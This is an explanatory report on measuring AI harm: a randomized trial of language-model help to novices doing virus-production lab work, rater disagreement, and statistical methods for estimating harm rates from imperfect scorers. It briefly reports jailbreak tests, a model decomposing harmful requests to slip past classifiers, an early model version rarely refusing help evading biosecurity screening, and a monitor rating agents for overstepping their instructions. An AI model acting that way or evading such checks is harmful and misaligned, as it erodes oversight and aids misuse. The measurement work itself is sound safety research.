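In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) observed novices in a randomized trial instead of relying on such estimates. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus as a stand-in.

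The participants received goals but no protocols, and no laboratory training except on safety. The models were the leading ones at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) succeeded.

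This result leaves open whether the models made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a cut of about three quarters in the success rate to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

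Other results favoured the models. On cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues afterwards added an analysis that combined all the tasks, and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

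Results were very different in tests on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, gives errors many chances to spoil later steps, and exposes bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A rater might well have labelled such answers as competent assistance, and StrongREJECT's rubric would have given them a higher score for being convincing.

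Unlike a response label, the trial also had a comparison group. When biosecurity experts reported alarming answers from several chatbots, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). A trial can test that claim by giving one group only a search engine, but a rater can't, because an answer looks the same whether or not the user could have found it by searching.

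Difficulty is also hard to judge from text. Forecasters, including subject experts, predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. Cell culture, however, was much easier for novices than the researchers had expected. These errors in both directions are a reason to distrust cost ratings that nobody has compared with actual attempts.

### Why the trial does not settle the question for later models

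Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk from frontier models. The models they tested date from mid-2025, many participants were inexperienced users, and 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded an image for advice. People may get better at using models, and developers may build tools around the models that do more of the work.

Wrong advice from the models was part of what held participants back, and later models may not give it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a think tank. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any assembly. The original analysis counted 56 participants with access to models as having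 requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main barrier.

However, many of the 56 had also requested the wrong materials. According to the notebooks, 27 people with models used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded at the bench, so the success rate there was 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better.

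The 41% may be too high a forecast for people with better models. Participants who worked out the right materials despite bad advice were perhaps more able than the rest, and so more likely to succeed in the laboratory. The reanalysis shows that the advice has improved, but only another trial could show how much better advice helps with laboratory work.

Even a trial that found a large effect would not measure harm in the world. The participants were paid volunteers who had a ready-made laboratory, did not have to obtain materials secretly and had no wish to hurt anyone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from models. Their estimate is a judgment that nobody can check by experiment.

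### Disagreement about what is harmful

Some harms can't be measured in a laboratory. The harm of a joke that demeans an ethnic group lies largely in how people receive it, so raters' reactions are more direct evidence of harm for such jokes than for weapon instructions. But raters disagree. The annotators Dai and colleagues hired agreed on about two thirds of the safety comparisons, and the two annotators in the study by Lee and colleagues agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

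Adding more raters averages out careless errors but not differences in values or experience. DICES, a public dataset of chatbot conversations released in 2023, was designed to show these differences. It keeps many safety ratings for each conversation, from people of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, whereas most datasets keep a single label.

Whether a policy meets a limit can depend on the rule for combining ratings. Suppose five people rate each of 1,000 responses. All five call 15 responses harmful, three of the five call another 25 harmful, and one of the five calls another 60 harmful.

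| A response counts as harmful if | True harm rate |
|---|---|
| all five raters say so | 1.5% |
| most raters say so | 4.0% |
| at least one rater says so | 10.0% |

A policy with a limit of 5% passes under the first two rules and fails under the third. If the 60 disputed responses insult a group to which one rater in five belongs, a majority vote will label all of them harmless, and hiring more raters in the same proportions won't change that. A developer that offers a guarantee for human-judged harm therefore needs to state who the raters are and how it combines their verdicts.

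Researchers can reduce disagreement by writing more detailed rules, but the labels then depend more on the rule writers' views. Help Net Security notes that HelpBench's checklists reflect the researchers' own standards of good advice. HelpBench's automated grader matched the experts closely on factual points but less closely on tone. Researchers can also raise agreement by leaving out disputed examples, as Chen and colleagues did when testing their judge, but a deployed policy will still produce such examples.

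### Harm across a conversation or a series of actions

Most of the guarantees described so far limit harm per response, but people use chatbots in conversations. If 0.1% of responses are harmful, independently of each other, about 4.9% of conversations with 50 responses contain at least one harmful response. If the harmful responses cluster in a few conversations, that share is lower, but the people in those conversations receive many harmful responses.

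Some conversations do harm even though no single response would be labeled harmful. A user with an eating disorder might ask for a low-calorie recipe every day for months. Each recipe is harmless, and only someone who reads the whole history would see the problem. Users can also exploit a scorer's lack of context. Chen and colleagues found that classifiers which blocked nearly all of a set of harmful requests let many of them through once a model had split each into innocuous-looking parts.

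An agent, meaning a language model that operates software by itself, can do damage without a user reading its response. Suppose an agent deletes a folder to free disk space. The command looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a company's accounts, so a rater would need to know the state of the computer before and after the command. The number of repetitions also matters, since a polite email that is harmless once may stop a small business from working if the agent sends it 50,000 times.

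The mathematics of a held-out test can cover these cases if the developer draws whole conversations or tasks at random and labels each one as a unit. The limit then applies to the share of harmful conversations or tasks. Labelling them takes much longer than labelling single answers, and simulated users or computers may differ from real ones. It is also harder to justify treating tasks as independent when many agents share files or exchange messages, because one mistake can spread.

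### Labelling content or measuring consequences

A strong argument for a standard based on content is that a developer controls what a model writes, but not what users do with it. The developer can train a model to meet the standard, and an outside tester can check whether it does before anyone gets hurt. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how testers received access to an OpenAI model on October 26 and found that an early version, with the external biological classifiers off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them, and released the model on November 17. The 22 days between access and release were too short for an eight-week trial.

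Labels are also cheaper than trials. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a post by one of its researchers, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. That is about $12,000 per participant. At the prices Lambert gives for human labels, $1.9 million would buy between 190,000 and 1.9 million labels, or fewer if the labelling required biologists.

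For rare and irreversible harms, evidence of consequences may come only after a disaster. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest way to misuse biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. On this view, a developer should restrict dangerous instructions even if most people who received them would fail. Some tests would also be unethical, such as letting participants make a dangerous pathogen or giving abuse victims bad advice at random to see how many come to harm.

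One argument for measuring consequences is that a safety guarantee is meant to keep people from getting hurt. A model can meet a content standard without serving that purpose, for example by refusing questions whose answers are in any textbook while leaving out a warning that an abuse victim needs. Refusals can also do harm, and some scientists whom SFist cites fear that tighter limits on biology would hold back medical research. Intuitions about a text's effects are also unreliable, as the forecasts for the laboratory trial showed. The trial's result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk, according to METR's post, and labelling more responses would not have given them a reason to do so.

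Trials have narrow results, though. This one tested whether novices could do a particular kind of laboratory work, and it would be much harder to run a study of experts designing something new. Four new frontier models were released during the trial.

The two kinds of evidence can support each other. The post proposes large trials about twice a year to show how far to trust the quicker tests that developers run on every model. For a harm guarantee, such a trial could show whether the responses that raters label harmful are the ones that help people do damage. Developers would rely on the labels between trials and tighten their safeguards if the next trial went badly. According to the post, this works only if the risk in the meantime is tolerable and the developer can still change the safeguards after release, which isn't possible once people have downloaded a model and can run it themselves.

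## Estimating the true harm rate from a small number of human labels

Several statistical methods estimate the true harm rate θ from a small calibration set of m responses that both people and the scorer have labelled, and a larger set of n responses that only the scorer has labelled. People judged m₁ of the calibration responses harmful and m₀ harmless. Some of the papers study whether answers are correct and treat "correct" as the positive case, but the formulas below always use "harmful".

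### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rearranging the earlier identity p = sθ + f(1 − θ) as p = f + (s − f)θ and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language models that act as judges. In the earlier table of 100 responses, p was 17%, s was 80% and f was 10%. The formula gives 7/70, or 10%, which is the true rate.

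The correction can fail badly when harm is rare. With a flagged rate of 2%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%, it gives a harm rate of −1.3%, which is impossible. If the false positive rate on these responses really were 3%, the scorer would flag about 3% of them even if none were harmful. So either the estimated false positive rate is too high or the flagged rate is too low by chance.

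A small error in f can cause this. If the 3% came from 9 false alarms among 300 harmless responses, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from 1.4% to 5.6%, and the estimate of θ ranges from 0.8% down to −4.8%. Rounding a negative result up to zero would make the policy look perfectly safe. The bound θ ≤ p/s, which is 2.5% here, is less precise but doesn't depend on f.

The standard error of the corrected estimate shows where the uncertainty comes from. In the notation used here, the formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive is

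√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f).

The first term shrinks as the scorer labels more responses, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. When θ is small, the uncertainty in s hardly matters because it is multiplied by θ², but the uncertainty in f counts almost in full.

For example, a policy might have a true harm rate of 1% and a scorer with s = 80% and f = 3%. To estimate θ to within 0.25 percentage points at 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 harmless calibration responses, even with unlimited scorer labels. Without the scorer, about 6,100 human labels on random responses would give the same precision. Correcting the scorer's estimate takes about five times as many human labels because false alarms outnumber harmful responses and the developer has to subtract them accurately.

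Lee, Zeng and colleagues make the estimate more precise for a given number of calibration labels by choosing the mix of harmless and harmful responses. They first collect a pilot set, for example ten of each, and use it to decide how many more of each to collect. With θ = 3%, s = 80% and f = 5%, the best mix under the formula above is about 18 harmless responses for every harmful one. A developer can only partly control this mix, because nobody knows whether a response is harmful until someone labels it.

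### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the scorer only to adjust for chance differences between samples. Its refined version, PPI++, estimates the harm rate as

human harm rate in the calibration set + λ · (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the calibration set).

The calibration set must be a random sample of the policy's own responses. If people judge 30 of 1,000 such responses harmful, the estimated harm rate is 3%. If the scorer flags 8% of those 1,000 responses but only 7% of another 10,000, the calibration sample probably contains slightly more harm than the policy's responses overall. With λ = 0.3, PPI++ subtracts 0.3 times that one-point difference, which lowers the estimate to 2.7%.

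The weight λ determines how much the scorer counts. At λ = 0, the method ignores the scorer, and λ = 1 gives the original version, PPI. As Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the weight that minimises the variance is

λ = n/(n + m) · θ(1 − θ)(s − f) / [p(1 − p)].

In practice the developer estimates it from the calibration data. With θ = 3%, s = 80% and f = 5%, it is about 0.3. The table compares the methods for this case, with 1,000 human labels on random responses and 10,000 scorer labels.

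| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.01 |
| PPI (λ = 1) | 0.77 |
| Human labels alone | 0.54 |
| PPI++ | 0.48 |

Only PPI++ improves on the human labels alone, and only slightly. The 10,000 scorer labels add as much precision as about 280 more human labels would. At Lambert's prices, the scorer labels are still worthwhile, since they would cost less than $100 and the extra human labels at least $280.

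Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, and PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI. They tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. For each of three pairs of models, they gave the methods 10% of the human votes, which was 41 to 49 votes. The 90% confidence intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. Those from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information. When the researchers used the judge's uncorrected verdicts, some of the intervals never contained the true value. The users' preferences split roughly evenly, so these widths don't carry over to rare harm.

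#### Why PPI++ degrades gently

Rogan–Gladen divides by s − f, the scorer's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so a poor scorer magnifies errors in the flagged rate. If s is 20% and f is 15%, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by 20 points. PPI++ weights the scorer's contribution by λ, which is small for a poor scorer. If the scorer is useless, the result is just the estimate from the human labels. For the scorer above and a harm rate of 3%, λ is about 0.01, so the same error moves the estimate by about 0.01 points.

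A drawback of PPI++ is that it needs human labels for the policy under test, because the first part of the formula is that policy's human-judged harm rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, works out what happens if a developer uses labels from another policy instead. The formula then starts from the other policy's harm rate, and the correction based on the scorer's flags has to cover the whole difference between the two rates. A difference of one point in harm produces a difference of only s − f points in flags, so λ must be 1/(s − f) to recover it. With that weight, PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula and loses its stability.

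PPI++ can also understate uncertainty when harm is rare. If people find no harmful responses in the calibration set, the usual formulas set both λ and the standard error to zero. A developer who labelled 20 responses and found no harm would get an estimate of 0% with a margin of error of zero, even though the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is 14%.

### A test of whether harm is below a limit

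A developer who wants to show that harm is below a limit needs a decision rule as well as an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides one that accounts for the scorer's errors and the uncertainty about those errors. A policy is presumed to have a harm rate at or above a limit α, and it passes only if the evidence against that is strong. The tolerated chance of passing a policy that is over the limit is δ.

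1. The developer estimates s and f from the calibration set.
2. The limit on harm becomes a limit on flags, α′ = f + (s − f)α. A policy exactly at the limit would have this flagged rate.
3. The developer subtracts a margin for uncertainty to get the threshold

   c = α′ − z · √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α² · s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − α)² · f(1 − f)/m₀],

   where z is 1.645 for δ = 5%.
4. The policy passes if the scorer flags a smaller share of the n responses than c.

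The three terms under the root are those of the Rogan–Gladen standard error, with the limit α in place of the unknown θ.

#### A worked test

In one example, the limit and δ are both 5%, and the scorer has s = 80% and f = 5%. The scorer has labelled 10,000 responses, and the calibration set contains 100 harmful and 900 harmless ones. The scorer would flag 5% + 75% × 5%, or 8.75%, of the responses from a policy exactly at the limit. The margin is 1.27 points, so a policy passes only if the scorer flags less than about 7.5% of its responses. By the Rogan–Gladen formula, that corresponds to a true harm rate of about 3.3%.

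A policy with that harm rate passes only about half the time, because the measured rate can fall on either side of the threshold. To pass four times in five, a policy needs a true harm rate of about 2.5%, half the limit.

About 80% of the variance behind the margin comes from f, 13% from the sample of 10,000 responses and 7% from s. Increasing the scorer labels from 10,000 to a million would therefore raise the harm rate at the threshold only from 3.3% to 3.4%, whereas increasing the harmless calibration responses from 900 to 3,600 would raise it to 3.9%.

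#### The Oracle Gap

Feng and colleagues compare their test with a hypothetical one, the oracle, that uses the exact values of s and f. They call the difference in performance the "Oracle Gap". In the worked example, the oracle would pass policies with up to 8.3% of their responses flagged, which corresponds to a harm rate of 4.4% instead of 3.3%.

They suggest narrowing the gap without more labels by assuming a plausible range for s and f, for example that a strong judge's sensitivity is above 80%. In their experiments, this helped most with fewer than 50 calibration labels. They warn that the test may pass unsafe models too often if the assumption is wrong. A range based on earlier policies would be hard to defend for a policy trained against the scorer, since that training can lower the scorer's sensitivity.

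One set of experiments used the SafeRLHF data, which contain human safety labels for responses from Alpaca-7B. In each of 1,000 trials, Feng and colleagues drew a small sample with human labels and a large one labelled only by a judge, then tested harm-rate limits between 1% and 99%. The judges were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The results broadly matched the theory. With a reliable judge, the test identified safe policies much more often than a test using only the human labels. PPI methods usually did better still, and no method beat the oracle. The trials varied the limit but used one language model with a fixed harm rate, so they don't test how well the method works as harm becomes rare.

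#### When human labels alone are better

The policy could also be tested with human labels alone. If people labelled 1,000 random responses, a plain test with the same limit and the same δ would pass the policy if fewer than about 3.9% of them were harmful. This threshold is more favourable than the 3.3% in the worked example, which used 10,000 scorer labels as well as 1,000 human labels.

Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the scorer helps. If the calibration set is a large random sample of the policy's responses and scorer labels are unlimited, their test is more powerful than the plain one only if

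(s − f)² > [α² · s(1 − s)/θ + (1 − α)² · f(1 − f)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)].

With a limit of 5%, a true harm rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 80%, f must be no higher than about 0.5%. In the simulations with a limit of 25%, the test clearly beat human labels alone at f = 5% and lost its advantage only at much higher values of f. A scorer that helps at a limit of 25% can therefore be useless at 5%. Most scorers in the studies described earlier wrongly flag far more than 0.5% of harmless responses.

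The scorer-based test is still useful when the calibration labels come from another source and people haven't labelled a random sample of the new policy's responses. But it then relies on the scorer making the same errors on both sets of responses.

#### How exact the 5% is

The paper describes its control of wrong passes as valid for finite samples, but its theorem limits the chance of a wrong pass to δ plus an error term. That term shrinks with the square root of each sample size, and its constant is unspecified. With 100 harmful calibration responses, 1/√100 is 10%, twice the 5% used for δ in the worked example, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the chance of a wrong pass is close to 5%. The simulations are better evidence that the error is usually small.

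The approximation is weakest when there are few harmful responses. If a scorer catches all ten harmful responses in a calibration set, the formula estimates its sensitivity, s, at 100% and adds no margin for error, since s(1 − s) is zero. The true sensitivity could be as low as 74%. If the scorer also has no false positives, a policy would pass a 5% limit with up to 4.6% of its responses flagged, but its true harm rate could be 6.3%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be imprecise for very small calibration sets and rare failures, and suggest exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bounds. Lee, Zeng and colleagues use a simpler adjustment in their confidence intervals. They add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each count, so 10 out of 10 becomes 11 out of 12, or 92%, and the formula includes a margin.

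### Reusing one calibration set for several models

A developer may want to save human labels by calibrating a scorer once and applying the result to every new policy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues present this reuse as an advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction. If s and f stay the same, the correction remains valid when the share of harmful responses changes, whereas PPI++ can become biased.

The condition fails if one policy's harmful responses are harder to detect than another's. Suppose policy A has a harm rate of 10%, and the scorer has s = 80% and f = 5% on its responses, so it flags 12.5% of them. Policy B has a harm rate of 15%, but s is 40% on its responses and f is the same, so the scorer flags 10.25% of them. Correcting both flag rates with A's values of s and f gives estimated harm rates of 10% for A and 7% for B, so the more harmful policy looks safer.

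Fiedler measures a scorer's quality with Youden's J, which in the notation used here is simply s − f. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. It has the same value whichever of the two labels counts as positive. If a developer estimates policy A's harm rate with policy B's calibration, the bias is

[(s_A − s_B) · θ_A + (f_A − f_B) · (1 − θ_A)] / J_B.

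When harm is rare, the second term dominates. If the harm rate is 1%, s is 80% for both policies, and f is 4% for A but 3% for B, the correction overstates A's harm rate by 1.3 points, which is more than the harm rate itself. If the two false positive rates are swapped, the corrected estimate for A falls below zero.

#### The MMLU-Pro case

Fiedler's evidence comes from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, so it concerns correct answers rather than harm. Because the questions have an answer key, he could check every estimate against the truth. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge then read each model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. He used a third of the questions for calibration. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95%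 confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology (true lead 4.8) | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

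In biology, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Applying Qwen's calibration to Gemma produced an estimated accuracy of 24%, when the true figure was 77%. The shared correction made a wrong conclusion worse and gave it a confidence interval that clearly excluded the true figure. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, led to the same reversal.

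In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. Because the judge is so weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the calibration questions, which may have favored Gemma by chance. It used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, but divided them between the two models.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking that the difference is close to zero before sharing a calibration set. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the confidence interval for the difference included zero and the shared correction still wrongly gave Qwen a definite lead. The check also requires labels for both models, so sharing saves much less labeling than intended.

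The case doesn't show how often such reversals happen with harm scorers. But a scorer's errors can differ between models and change with training, so it is especially risky to use the same calibration when comparing a policy before and after safety training.

### Labelling responses that the scorer did not flag

A developer can avoid assumptions about s and f by having people label random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged responses. If v is the share of flagged responses that are harmful and w the share of unflagged ones, then

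θ = p · v + (1 − p) · w.

The formula is exact for any scorer. A poor one only makes w larger or v smaller, and the human labels reveal both.

The unflagged sample matters most for a safety guarantee because it is the only source of information about missed harm. If w, the harm rate among unflagged responses, were 0.1%, a random sample of 3,000 of them would have about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of containing no harmful ones. So if people label 3,000 and find none, the upper limit on w at 95% confidence is about 0.1%. In general, finding no harm in k responses gives a limit of about 3/k.

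If the scorer blocks every response it flags, w is the harm rate among the responses that users see, and the 0.1% applies to it directly. If nothing blocks the flagged responses, users see them too. For a flagged rate of 2%, θ is then at most about 2.1%, even if every flagged response is harmful. Labelling some of the flagged responses would tighten this limit.

Showing that w is very low is still expensive. To show that it is below 0.01%, people would have to label about 30,000 unflagged responses without finding a harmful one, which would cost between $30,000 and $300,000 or more at Lambert's prices. A single harmful response among them would raise the upper limit on w to about 0.016%.

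#### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling means sampling separately from groups, here the flagged and the unflagged responses. It lets the developer choose how many responses to label in each group. The best split gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels.

In a hypothetical audit, a scorer has checked 100,000 responses and flagged 2,000. Of the flagged responses, 800 are harmful, as are 196 of the other 98,000, so the harm rate is about 1%. People can label 3,000 responses. The best split for estimating the harm rate is about 550 flagged responses and 2,450 unflagged ones. A random sample of 3,000 would contain only about 60 flagged responses.

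| Method, with 3,000 human labels | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.27 |
| Human labels alone, random sample | 0.18 |
| PPI++, random sample | 0.15 |
| Stratified sample | 0.10 |

People would have to label about 10,000 random responses to match the stratified sample. PPI++ and stratified sampling use the scorer in a similar way. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, when both labels are yes or no, PPI++ with the best λ is equivalent in large samples to estimating v and w from a random calibration set and weighting them by the flagged rate. The stratified sample's advantage comes from choosing which responses people label.

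The developer doesn't know v and w in advance, so they have to estimate the best split from a small pilot. A poor guess at the split makes the estimated harm rate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the sampling within each group is random. In the audit above, people would find about 220 harmful responses in the flagged sample but only about five in the unflagged one. With so few, the developer should use exact binomial limits for w instead of the standard error.

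#### Searching for rare harm without biasing the estimate

Most scorers give a number as well as a verdict, and harmful responses may be more common just below the cutoff. People can then label more of the high-scoring responses and correct for the uneven sampling by weighting. If a response had a 10% chance of selection and people find it harmful, it counts as ten harmful responses. The general formula in the paper by Chen, Lu and colleagues likewise divides each human correction by the probability that people label a response of that kind.

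Of the 98,000 unflagged responses, people might label 10% of the 4,900 with the highest scores and 2% of the other 93,100, which makes 2,352 labels. If they find ten harmful responses in the first group and one in the second, they would estimate 10 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 150 harmful responses in total. They could easily have found none or two in the second group instead, which would have made the estimate 100 or 200.

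If none of the 1,862 labelled responses in the second group were harmful, the upper limit on the group's harm rate would still be 0.16%, or about 150 responses. Labelling only the high-scoring group would save money, but no weighting can make up for responses that had no chance of selection. Such a design would overlook the kind of confident misses that Lee, Moon and colleagues found in their *Jev-as-a-Reward* experiments.

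A second scorer can direct the search in the same way, by making responses more likely to be selected when the two scorers disagree. The estimate stays valid even if the second scorer is poor, because its scores affect only which responses are sampled. Some of the responses that both scorers pass still need labels. In the *Escaping Alignment* audit, three of 96 such responses were harmful, which greatly changed the results.

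### What the methods assume about labels and prompts

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that raters agree or that a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements. Feng and colleagues note that safety labels are often noisy because people disagree, and suggest that future methods treat the true label as unknown.

Raters' false alarms matter most when harm is rare. If the true harm rate is 0.1% and raters wrongly call 0.5% of harmless responses harmful, they will report a rate of 0.6%. Having a second person recheck every response that the first called harmful removes many false alarms with little extra work, but it doesn't catch harm that the first rater overlooked. If raters miss 20% of harmful responses, finding none in 3,000 gives an upper limit of 0.125% on the harm rate instead of 0.1%. The developer can learn that miss rate only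 from a more careful set of labels.

The calculations also require independent draws. If the 3,000 unflagged responses consist of ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and the answers to one prompt are usually all harmful or all harmless, the sample provides little more information than 300 independent responses would. The limit would then be about 1%. Drawing one response for each of 3,000 prompts avoids the problem.

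Developers must also choose the scorer and its cutoff before they look at the calibration labels. If they try five scorers on the same labels and report the one that lets the policy pass, the chance of a wrong pass can be as high as 25% instead of 5%. Feng and colleagues recommend a separate set of labels for choosing the scorer. If that isn't possible, a standard correction is to limit the chance of a wrong pass to 1% in each of the five tests.

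Like the bounds described earlier, these methods assume that the policy and the mix of prompts stay the same after the audit. So the resulting limit on the harm rate doesn't cover jailbreaks that users invent later, no matter how many responses people label.

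## How developers and outside testers check their scorers

Developers publish harm rates mainly in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which a grader finds nothing in the model's response or actions that OpenAI's policies disallow. This equals 1 − p, where p is the flagged rate. The test conversations resemble real use, but OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. The results therefore don't estimate how often ordinary users receive harmful responses.

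In describing this metric, OpenAI doesn't report the grader's error rate or its agreement with human raters, or say whether the same grader supplied rewards during training. Readers can compare Astra with the older models in the same table, but they can't calculate an upper limit on the true harm rate from the safe completion rate, because the bound θ ≤ p/s requires the grader's sensitivity.

For cybersecurity, the card gives an average score instead of a share. Each response scores from 0 for clearly disallowed behaviour to 1 for safe behaviour. An average of 0.95 could mean that 5% of responses scored 0 or that 10% scored 0.5, with the rest scoring 1.

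### Intervals around graded results

OpenAI publishes 95% confidence intervals for a test of jailbreaks written by attacker models. The table shows the share of attacks in which each model refused to give unsafe help.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) |
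| Violence, moderate | 21.6% (17.6–25.7) | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) |

Ordinary grader errors can't explain the gap between the two models. For the models to be equally safe on high-risk biology, the grader would have had to miss 97% of Astra's unsafe answers while catching all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. However, the comparison favours Astra because the attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. To test whether the improvement generalises, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

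Grader errors matter more for Astra's own rate. On cybersecurity, the grader flagged 8.5% of answers as unsafe. If it caught 80% of the unsafe answers and flagged no safe ones, the true refusal rate would be 89.4%, still inside the published interval. If it caught only half of the unsafe answers, the rate would be 83%, well below the interval.

Anthropic also reported a margin of error in its August 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, where 98.76% of responses to harmful requests were harmless, give or take 0.29 points. If this is a 95% interval, it implies about 5,500 independent responses. The corresponding range for the harmful share is 0.95% to 1.53%, but grader errors could put the true share outside it. The true share would be about 1.65% if the grader missed a quarter of the harmful responses and flagged no harmless ones, and about 0.24% if it caught every harmful response but wrongly flagged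 1% of the harmless ones.

Changes to the test also make rates hard to compare over time. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model's harmless response rate was 97.84%, 1.4 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6's. But Anthropic had added a category for illegal and controlled substances and rearranged others, so readers can't tell from the summary's figures how much of the drop came from the model. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic counts both "failed" and "borderline" responses in a test on election integrity, and a harm rate for such a test depends on whether it includes the borderline ones.

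### Correcting a known bias

HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, gives points for each item on a checklist, so longer answers tend to score higher. OpenAI corrects for this by subtracting points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adding points to shorter ones. On the version for clinicians, the penalty is 1.47 points for every 500 extra characters. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the penalty lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

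The correction was less reliable for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later. On the main version of HealthBench, its answers averaged only 977 characters, and the correction raised its score from 47.1 to 53.2. OpenAI notes that such answers are shorter than those used to calibrate the correction. A harm scorer with a known bias, such as giving better scores to answers that apologize, would pose the same problem. Developers can measure the bias on existing models and correct for it, but the correction may not fit the way a new model writes.

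### A monitor that reads the model's reasoning

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated its use on 54,218 coding tasks from employees' past work with AI agents. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn for every task, while another language model imitated the software tools. A monitor then rated how seriously each model had overstepped its instructions, from 0 to 4. OpenAI reports that the monitor rated 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's at 3 or higher. A difference that large would very rarely arise by chance.

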